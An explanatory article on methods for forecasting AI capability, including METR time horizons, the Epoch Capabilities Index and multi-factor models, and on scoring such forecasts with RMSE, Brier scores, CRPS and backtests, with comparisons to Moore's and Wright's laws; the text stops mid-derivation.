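# How well simple trend extrapolations of AI capability have predicted later results

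## What is being compared: trend lines and forecasts with many inputs

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort methods of forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) capability into expert surveys, prediction markets and other crowd forecasts, models based on computing power, and extrapolations of measured trends.

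A simple extrapolation fits a curve to past performance and extends it by date alone, using two or three fitted numbers. A multi-factor forecast also models causes of progress, such as computing power, algorithms, data, labour, policy or competition. Similarly, one can forecast a town's population by extending the line through old census figures or by modelling births, deaths and migration separately. The second method can account for a factory closure, which the line would miss, but only if the forecaster gets the effect of closures on migration roughly right.

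### Benchmarks, saturation and the frontier

Most of the record of past performance comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Each benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that weak models all score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even when one is far better than another. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, which leaves forecasters with a short stretch of usable data from each.

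Forecasters usually fit their curves to the frontier, the best performance any model has reached by a given date, so the frontier can only rise or stay flat. Companies also release small, cheap models, but including them would lower the line and add little information about what is possible.

A straight line is the easiest curve to extend, so the next step is to find a scale on which past results lie roughly straight. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year, the logarithm does this: 1, 2, 4 and 8 become evenly spaced. Percentages need different treatment, because a straight line through them will sooner or later pass 100%. The usual remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

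logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are about the same size. A straight line in logits is an S-curve in percentages, slow at both ends and fast in the middle, and Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores roughly follow such a curve over time. But the logit magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. A move from 98% to 99% is as large as one from 50% to 67%, so a few mislabelled questions on a nearly saturated benchmark can distort the trend.

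### The time horizon

A score of 60% means little outside its own benchmark. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to get around this by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and the geometric mean of the successful times became a task's length. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. Each AI model then attempted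 each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's human time. Each AI model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the gap is fivefold, the formula gives a model about a 35% chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and about a 65% chance on a task half as long as that horizon.

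People often misread the number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI typically finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project involved, who are slower than its regular staff.

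Dates enter only after all this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the logistic fits make no use of release dates, so nothing in them forces horizons to grow steadily, or to grow at all. To get a trend, METR takes the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon and fits a straight line against release date:

log H(t) = a + bt

H(t) is now the frontier horizon at date t, a sets the level at the starting date, and b is the growth rate. If H doubles over a period T, then bT = ln 2 (using natural logarithms), so the doubling time is T = ln 2 / b.

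Suppose the horizon is 1 hour today and doubles every 6 months (both numbers are invented). Then b is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.39 per year. The horizon is e^1.39, or 4 hours, after one year and 64 hours after three. Small differences in b compound quickly. The three-year figure would be about 147 hours with a doubling time of 5 months, and about 35 hours with 7 months.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is between eleven and twelve doublings.

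The slope of this line is more certain than its level. If every human time is too long by the same factor, log H shifts by a constant, which changes a but not b. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 207 days per doubling, an error of that size would shift the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about eight months.

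Equal steps on the log scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

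Like any other benchmark, the task suite can saturate. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was enough only briefly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

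### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pooled existing benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. This is difficult because most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. The dataset of Ho and colleagues, whose method the index applies, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or fewer than one in five of the possible pairings.

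Overlap fills the gaps. Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. Test 2 compares the two models directly. Once their relative ability is known, A's score on test 1 and B's on test 3 give an idea of how hard those tests are relative to each other, and a third model that has taken only test 3 can then go on the same scale as A. Educational testers have long used this approach, item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

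expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates all of these values at once to match the known scores as closely as possible.

A benchmark's slope affects how quickly it saturates. Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, about 145, but ARC-AGI is much steeper: a model needs roughly 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and roughly 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply but saturates soon after, while WeirdML separates them less well but over a wider range.

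Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A year's gain at the frontier is therefore meaningful in points but not as a percentage. As with the time horizon, the scores are calculated without release dates or computing power. Epoch AI's *Overview* now counts 41 benchmarks in the index.

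The index can be extrapolated without taking a logarithm because it already measures capability on a logit-like scale. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also matched their scores to METR's horizons and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises about linearly with capability. A linear rise in capability therefore implies roughly exponential growth in the horizon, though not necessarily at the rate METR found. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 annually, while METR's 207-day doubling time gives a factor of about 3.4.

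A single number also doesn't show how a model is specialised. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models handle images.

### Forecasts with many inputs

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation leaves out the factors driving the trend, which might slow. Multi-factor forecasts try to include them. One such factor is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to an OpenAI analysis cited by Kwa and colleagues, training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

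Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier from 2019, needed about 44 times fewer training operations than AlexNet did in 2012 to reach the same accuracy. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. If a developer has three times the compute and its algorithms need half as much, its effective compute is six times as large.

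METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is compact enough to show how a forecast chains these quantities. Its two equations are:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log E))

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is C · S. The top equation gives how fast efficiency improves. More researchers and more compute speed it up, and a larger β means that each further gain is harder to find. As f rises, the human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so L is divided by 1 − f. In the lower equation, f follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The higher f then feeds back into the top equation and speeds up research.

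METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Together, these give a 13-fold annual rise in effective compute. Under its range of values for v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. At a constant 13-fold a year, ignoring the feedback, that would take 7 to 20 months.

The equations also show that the two kinds of forecast can take the same form. The multi-factor forecast assumes growth paths for researchers and compute, and these are largely extrapolations themselves. If C and S both grow at constant rates, log(C · S) is a straight line in time, and so is the logit of f. The multi-factor forecast then reduces to a + bt. It can differ from a trend line only when an input changes pace or the feedback becomes strong. In those cases it has an advantage, because a forecaster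 who expects a chip shortage, for example, can lower C and rerun the calculation, whereas a trend line has no compute term to adjust.

The main forecasts use from two to more than thirty inputs. The AI Futures Model, which uses the most, is a detailed simulation of AI development as AI takes over more of the work.

| Forecast | Numbers to set | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon line (Kwa and colleagues) | 2 | date | task length |
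| Capability line (Ho and colleagues) | 2 | date | capability score |
| Curve with a changing growth rate | 3 | date | either of the above |
| METR's simpler model | 8 | researchers, compute, efficiency | share of AI research automated |
| AI Futures Model | 33 | these, plus time horizon and research judgement | dates of automated coding and superintelligence |

The methods also differ in where their numbers come from. Forecasters estimate a trend line's two numbers from measurements, while METR describes the assumptions behind its eight numbers as "basically educated guesses". METR built the smaller model partly because complex models, though they can be more accurate, are more sensitive to their assumptions and more prone to overfitting (matching quirks of past data that will not recur).

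The differences in the last column make the two kinds of forecast hard to compare directly. A forecast of next year's time horizon can be checked within months, while a forecast of automated research may not be settled until the 2030s. METR thinks that testing its model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The question is therefore which kind of forecast has come closer to later results, and on which outcomes.

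## How a forecast of AI capability is scored

A forecast can be off by many benchmark points but only a few months, or the reverse. Graders therefore have to choose a unit before they can say which forecast came closer.

### Errors in points, doublings and months

The error of a single forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. The usual way to combine many errors is the root mean square error (RMSE):

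RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

Suppose a forecaster predicts scores of 60%, 70% and 80% on three benchmarks, and the results are 63%, 66% and 92%. The errors are 3, −4 and 12 points, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is 7.5 points. This is higher than the average error ignoring signs, 6.3 points, because squaring gives the 12-point miss more weight. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) also describes the mean error, which keeps the signs and so reveals bias. Here it is +3.7 points, so the forecasts were too low on average.

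Raw errors work badly for anything that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon. Suppose two forecasts of 4 and 40 hours meet outcomes of 8 and 44 hours. Both miss by 4 hours, but one is off by a factor of two and the other by 10%. A log scale separates them:

error in doublings = log₂(outcome / forecast)

Measured in doublings, the errors are 1 and 0.14. On this scale, a forecast of twice the actual value is as wrong as a forecast of half the actual value.

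People who have to prepare for a capability often care most about its date:

error in time = date reached − date forecast

For a quantity that doubles steadily, this is easy to get from the error in doublings. If the horizon doubles every six months and is one doubling above the forecast, it is six months early. Benchmark percentages have no such fixed conversion, because they follow an S-curve. Take an invented forecast that puts a score at 50% in January 2027 and has its logit rise by 0.5 a month:

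| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 50% | 73% | +23 | 2 months early |
| January 2028 | 99.8% | 95% | −5 | 6 months late |

The forecast curve reaches 73% in March 2027, so the 23-point miss is a timing error of only two months. The curve passes 95% around the end of June 2027, so a model that first reaches 95% in January 2028 is about six months late, though only 5 points below the forecast.

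Hewamalage and colleagues warn that people looking at a chart notice the horizontal gap between the forecast line and the line of actual results, while RMSE measures the vertical gap. Where the lines are steep, a forecast can look accurate and still have a large RMSE.

### Ranges, probabilities and distributions

Many forecasters give a range rather than a single number. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges:

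coverage = number of outcomes inside their range / number of outcomes

If five of a forecaster's ten 80% intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 50% and the intervals were probably too narrow. But ten is a small sample. Even when a forecaster's 80% intervals are exactly right, six or fewer out of ten will contain the outcome about one time in eight.

Coverage alone is also easy to game, since a forecast that the time horizon will be between one second and one century will always come true. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

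The outcome can be uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide enough to be compatible with forecasts of both 8 hours and 50 hours.

For yes/no questions, the standard measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some model will exceed 90% on a benchmark by December. The score is 0.09 if one does and 0.49 if none does. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

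Because the gap between p and o is squared, forecasters get their lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. If the score were the plain gap, the forecaster could expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs.

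The ignorance score, another proper scoring rule, is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98 and the ignorance score is 6.6. At 0.01%, the Brier score would be just under 1, but the ignorance score would double to 13.3.

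Simulations of AI progress usually produce a whole distribution of possible outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to these. It takes each possible threshold, finds the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at or below this?", and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most the threshold y, and x is the actual outcome. The term 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at or above x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to horizons of 10 and 20 hours, and the outcome is 10. For every threshold between 10 and 20 hours, F(y) is 0.5 and 1{y ≥ x} is 1, so the squared difference is 0.25. Multiplying that by the 10-hour span gives a CRPS of 2.5 hours.

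A forecast of exactly 15 hours would have scored 5 hours, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this lets graders compare single numbers directly with distributions. A grader can therefore compare a trend line that gives only one number with a simulation that gives a full distribution.

The CRPS also depends on the scale of the quantity. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) explains that averages of such scores give different weight to more and less uncertain forecasts. Misses on horizons of hundreds of hours would far outweigh misses on horizons of a few minutes, so it is safer to take logarithms before scoring here too.

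### Skill against a plain forecast

An RMSE of 7.5 points could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard the outcomes were to predict. A skill score compares the forecast with a naive baseline, a deliberately plain forecast that any other method should beat:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a tie with the baseline scores 0, and anything worse than the baseline is negative.

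The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecast scores well. Suppose the time horizon rises by two doublings in a year, and a multi-factor forecast misses by 0.5 doublings while a trend line misses by 0.4. The multi-factor forecast has a skill of 0.75 against a forecast of no change, which misses by 2, but −0.25 against the trend line. Hewamalage and colleagues consider the no-change forecast a strong baseline for series that wander without direction, such as share prices. But frontier AI capability has kept rising, so almost any forecast beats one of no change, and a trend line is the harder baseline to beat.

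Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same cases. Otherwise, a forecaster with easier questions may appear more skilled.

Skill scores are also biased when there are few forecasts. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good methods with normally distributed errors. When one is scored against the other using mean squared error over N forecasts, the skill score should average 0 but instead averages 1 − N/(N − 2). With ten forecasts, this is −0.25, so a method as good as its baseline looks worse on average. Wheatcroft suggests reporting the difference between the two methods' scores, which doesn't have this bias.

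### Fits, backtests and forward forecasts

These measures can be applied to three kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest is a fit to past data, because the forecaster used those results to draw the curve, and adding parameters almost always brings the curve closer to them. A backtest is stronger because it fits a method to data up to a past date and scores it on the data that followed. The strongest is a forward forecast, published before anyone knew the outcome, because the forecaster could not have adjusted the method to match it.

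The gap between a fit and a backtest can be large. Suppose five half-yearly readings of the frontier, in doublings since the start, are 0, 1, 2, 3.5 and 5. A straight line through all five has an RMSE of 0.19 doublings. Expanding-window cross-validation, the most common kind of backtest for short series, goes like this:

1. Fit a line to the first three readings. It predicts 3 for the fourth, which turns out to be 3.5, so the error is 0.5.
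2. Add the fourth reading and fit the line again. It now predicts 4.5 for the fifth, which turns out to be 5, so the error is again 0.5.
3. Combine the errors. The RMSE is 0.5 doublings.

The error is more than two and a half times as large as before because each line predicts a reading that wasn't used to fit it. Both errors are also positive, a hint that growth is speeding up. This is harder to see in the single fit.

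Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtests each curve by fitting it to at least four or five data points, scoring its predictions for later models, then adding one data point and repeating. It calculates the RMSE for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) adds data in larger steps. It sorts 38 models by release date into four groups, fits its methods to the first group and tests them on the second, then fits them to the first two and tests them on the third, and so on.

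Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that if the data are split only once, one outlier or sudden jump can make a poor method beat a better one. Ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the models at random before splitting them, would put later models in the training data. Part of the task would then be filling gaps between known results, which is easier than forecasting.

A forecaster can also use a window of fixed length, dropping the oldest reading as each new one arrives. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series, because it uses all the data. AI series are usually short. The old readings in an expanding window can, however, keep the trend line from matching the new growth rate after a change.

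A backtest cannot reveal a break in the trend that happens after the data ends, however the data is split. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that when such a break occurs, even a careful backtest will grossly underestimate future errors. For example, a method that did well while computing power grew quickly may do badly if chip supply stalls.

Forward forecasts avoid hindsight, but they are slow and few exist. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods in a backtest, then in February 2025 published forecasts for January 2026 using one that had done well.

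### Ways a score can mislead

People who design a backtest already know the results, so they can easily pick a curve that fits those results. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four capability measures, each prepared in four ways, and some of those 128 fits will do well by luck. It reduced this risk by choosing its main forecasting distance, six months, in advance. It also checked whether leaving out any single observation would change which curve came first.

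Later revisions to scores can also give a backtest information that forecasters would not have had. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates all models and benchmarks together, so today's score for a 2024 model depends partly on results from later models. A strict backtest would recalculate the index using only the results available at the forecast date. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated their own summary of benchmark scores this way at each step of their backtest.

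Another bias comes from which benchmarks remain in use. Fitting a trend requires a benchmark that stayed useful across many model releases, which rules out tests that models saturated almost at once. Researchers also have little reason to keep running a test on which scores don't improve. The remaining benchmarks probably show smoother progress than a full set would.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar bias in questions written in hindsight from news reports. If a company shut down in 2024, the 2025 news would contain little about it, so few of the questions would concern it. But a forecaster in early 2024 could have faced many questions about its 2025 results.

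Data points may also be less independent than they look. Outsiders generally guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all continue the same base model, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Rival companies also adopt the same techniques and buy the same chips, so a forecast that is too low for one model will probably be too low for the next. If n errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

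n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors for estimating the average. Twelve errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Frequent small releases make this worse by giving busy periods more weight. Epoch AI therefore also scored its curves on values interpolated day by day.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline overcounts events that happen early. A question about what will happen "by the end of 2028" can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only at the end. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 50% chance by then, and three have happened by the end of 2026. A grader who counts only settled questions will see that all three came true and conclude that the forecaster was far too cautious, even though the final count may well be five, matching the forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using a question only when a grader could already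 verify every possible answer.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from an essay that forecast artificial general intelligence (broadly human-level AI) by 2027. It rates three as "on track", one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. "On track" is a new forecast that the prediction will come true, so counting it as a success would be premature.

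When a forecast is worded vaguely, people can dispute whether it came true even after its date has passed. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described companies as "frequently" updating their models. One reader took this to mean daily or weekly updates and objected that the scenario never defined the word. Exact measures can also be badly chosen. The scenario's largest quantitative miss by mid-2026 was on public awareness of AI, for which it relied on one survey that showed no change. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) raises the possibility that a different measure would have been better, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

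### The pace-of-progress multiplier

A scenario such as AI 2027 contains predictions in many units, including dollars, benchmark points and amounts of computing power. To combine them, the AI Futures Project uses a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. One way to calculate it is:

pace = time the forecast allowed for the progress / time the progress took

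Suppose a forecast has the time horizon doubling every three months, from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, but the actual horizon after a year is 8 hours. The forecast put the horizon at 8 hours after nine months, so actual progress ran at 9/12, or 0.75, of the forecast pace. A grader can then rescale the rest of the scenario by dividing its times by 0.75, which moves an event from month 24 to month 32. This assumes that progress continues at the same fraction of the forecast pace.

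Averaging can conceal large errors in opposite directions. If revenue grows at 1.6 times the predicted pace and capability at 0.4 times, the average is exactly 1, and the scenario appears to be on schedule. The average distance from 1, which is 0.6 here, would reveal these errors. Similarly, when AI 2027 was graded, the 80% figure for company finances combined revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, with valuation, which was moving at 44% of the predicted speed. One of the scenario's authors explained this in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

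The score also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen predictions in the AI Futures Project's first grading concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally gave an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping them by category first, so that computing power counted only once, gave 58% to 66%.

The multiplier also depends on which curve the grader treats as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model. The same measurements gave a multiplier of 0.66 against the curve the group originally displayed, which contained an error.

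Overestimating the starting level can make growth look slow. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and predicts a rise to 2. Better evidence later puts the starting value at 1.1 and the current one at 1.6. The increase was 0.5, as predicted. Measured from the original starting value, however, the increase is only 0.1, which gives a pace of 0.2 times the predicted one if the forecast rose steadily. The AI Futures Project had this problem with its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, because it lowered its figure for early 2025 after publishing the scenario.

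Successive gradings of a forecast may cover different predictions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* put the overall pace at 70% to 90% after dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, so part of the apparent improvement could come from grading a different set of predictions.

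## When an extra variable should help: statistical theory and the record of other technologies

Adding a real cause of progress to a trend line can make its forecasts worse, because the forecaster must estimate how strongly the cause affects progress and predict how the cause itself will change. Both steps add error.

### The condition for including a variable

Take a capability score that rises along a trend line but also depends on training compute, which has a trend of its own. Let u be the amount by which compute is above or below its trend, measured in powers of ten, so that u = 0.3 means about twice as much compute as the trend implies. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth b points, then:

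score = trend + b·u + noise

The noise hurts every forecast equally, so it drops out of the comparison. A simple extrapolation ignores u and misses by b·u. Since u averages zero, the average squared miss is:

cost of leaving u out = b² · Var(u)

A multi-factor forecast needs an estimate of b, written b̂, and a forecast of u, written û. Let û = u + v, where v is the error in the compute forecast. The forecaster adds b̂·û to the trend but should have added b·u, and the gap has two parts:

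b̂·û − b·u = b·v + (b̂ − b)·û

Suppose v averages zero and is independent of u, and the error in b̂ also averages zero and is independent of both. Squaring the gap and averaging then gives:

cost of including u = b² · Var(v) + SE(b)² · E[û²]

SE(b) is the standard error of b̂, the typical size of its error, and E[û²] equals Var(u) + Var(v). Including u improves the forecast if the squared error it adds is smaller than b² · Var(u).

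As an invented example, let b be 5 points, the standard deviation (SD) of u be 0.3, and SE(b) be 2. Leaving compute out costs 25 × 0.09 = 2.25 squared points, a typical miss of 1.5 points. The cost of including it depends on how well the forecaster can predict compute:

| SD(v) | Cost of misjudging compute | Cost of misjudging b | Total with compute | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.25 |
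| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.72 | 2.97 | 2.25 |

Compute matters equally in all three rows. Including it helps when SD(v) is 0.2 and hurts when it is 0.3, and the break-even point is about 0.255. In general, including the variable helps if

Var(v) / Var(u) < (b² − SE(b)²) / (b² + SE(b)²)

If SE(b) is larger than b, the right-hand side is negative, so compute is not worth including even with a perfect forecast of it. For the same reason, a model that includes many weak causes can forecast badly. If ten inputs each have a b of 1, an SD of 0.3 and a standard error of 2, leaving them all out adds 0.9 squared points to the expected squared error. Including them adds 3.6, even if the forecaster knows the future value of every one.

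Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, derive nearly the same rule for the case in which the forecaster knows the input's future value. They define

ψ² = T · b² · (1 − ρ²) / σ²

Here T is the number of past observations, σ is the size of the noise, and ρ is the correlation between this input and the one already in the model (with both scaled to a variance of 1). ψ is roughly the effect divided by its standard error, and a forecaster should keep the variable if ψ is above 1. The correlation matters because the effects of two inputs that move together are hard to tell apart.

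Nobody knows the true ψ, so forecasters have to use an estimate to decide whether to include a variable. Researchers usually keep a variable only if a result as strong as the one they found would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time. Castle and colleagues recommend a looser cut-off of about 16% for forecasting, because dropping a useful variable also makes forecasts less accurate.

Ashley (1983), in *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, found that commercial forecasts of the wider economy were so inaccurate as inputs that a model using only the past values of the target series was preferable. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) turned Ashley's criterion for judging such inputs into formal tests.

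The forecaster in the bottom row of the table took each compute forecast at face value. More caution would partly remedy the problem. For example, halving every û would lower the figure from 2.97 to about 1.31, well below 2.25. But choosing the right amount of caution requires a track record showing how inaccurate compute forecasts usually are.

### Why the date can stand in for the causes

While compute stays close to its trend, Var(u) is small and there is little to gain by including it. It is also harder to estimate b, because the forecaster has seen few departures from the trend to learn from. With n past models and noise of size σ, the standard error is roughly:

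SE(b) ≈ σ / (√n · SD(u))

The standard error of 2 used above comes from eleven models and noise of 2 points. If compute had strayed from its trend by only 0.1, or about 25%, leaving it out would add 0.25 squared points of error, while including it would add at least 0.36, even with a perfect compute forecast. The date alone does better here because it already accounts for the steady part of every input's growth, including inputs that nobody has measured.

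Forecasters can also take b from theory or judgement, as METR did for the eight numbers in its simpler model. The error in that judgement then replaces SE(b). This can help when data are scarce, but only if the judgement is good.

The case for an extra variable is strongest when an input leaves its trend. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* works through an example with 50 observations, an effect four times its standard error, and an input that suddenly jumps by four standard deviations. The results in the published version depend heavily on what the forecaster knows about the jump:

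| What the forecaster knows | Squared error without the variable, relative to the model with it |
|---|---|
| The jump comes after the forecast date, and the forecaster knows its size | 5.6 times |
| The jump comes after the forecast date, and the forecaster expects the input's past average | 1.0 times |
| The jump has just happened, and the forecaster carries the latest value forward | 2.1 times |

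In the middle row, both models miss the jump and do equally badly. Similarly, a compute term helps an AI forecast when a chip shortage has begun or the forecaster has good reason to expect one, but not when the shortage is unexpected.

A sudden change also makes irrelevant variables more harmful. If the input that jumps has no effect, leaving it out reduces the squared error by 29% in the same example. The model that includes it has fitted a small false effect to noise, and the jump magnifies the resulting error.

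### Moore's law against Wright's law

Other technologies provide far more cases than AI for testing these ideas. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, sorts the usual curves into S-curves, exponential laws and experience curves. An exponential law uses only the date, whereas an experience curve relates a product's cost to the total amount manufactured so far.

Moore's law, originally about the number of transistors on a chip, is the best-known exponential law. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, is an experience curve in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law is therefore a simple extrapolation over time, while Wright's law adds cumulative production as a possible cause of the falling cost.

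Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. Each had between 10 and 39 years of data on both cost and production. The researchers backtested each law from every possible starting year. They also tried a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, and three others:

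- Goddard's law, which uses annual production.
- A model by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which uses both annual and cumulative production.
- A model by Nordhaus, which uses both cumulative production and the date.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short range. The Sinclair model did worse at long range, which the researchers attributed to overfitting from its extra parameter. Nordhaus's model fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

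That failure fits the theory. Production and the date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate in a model that includes both, and the standard errors become large. Forecast errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining laws.

Wright's law also had an advantage, because it predicts cost at a given level of production and the test supplied production figures that a real forecaster would have had to predict (v was zero in the notation above). Its narrow lead over Moore's law is therefore an upper estimate of what production data would have added in practice.

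The near-tie has a simple explanation, which Sahal proposed in 1979. Suppose cumulative production x grows at a steady rate r, and cost follows Wright's law with exponent w:

x = x₀ · e^(rt) and cost = B · x^(−w), so cost = B · x₀^(−w) · e^(−wrt)

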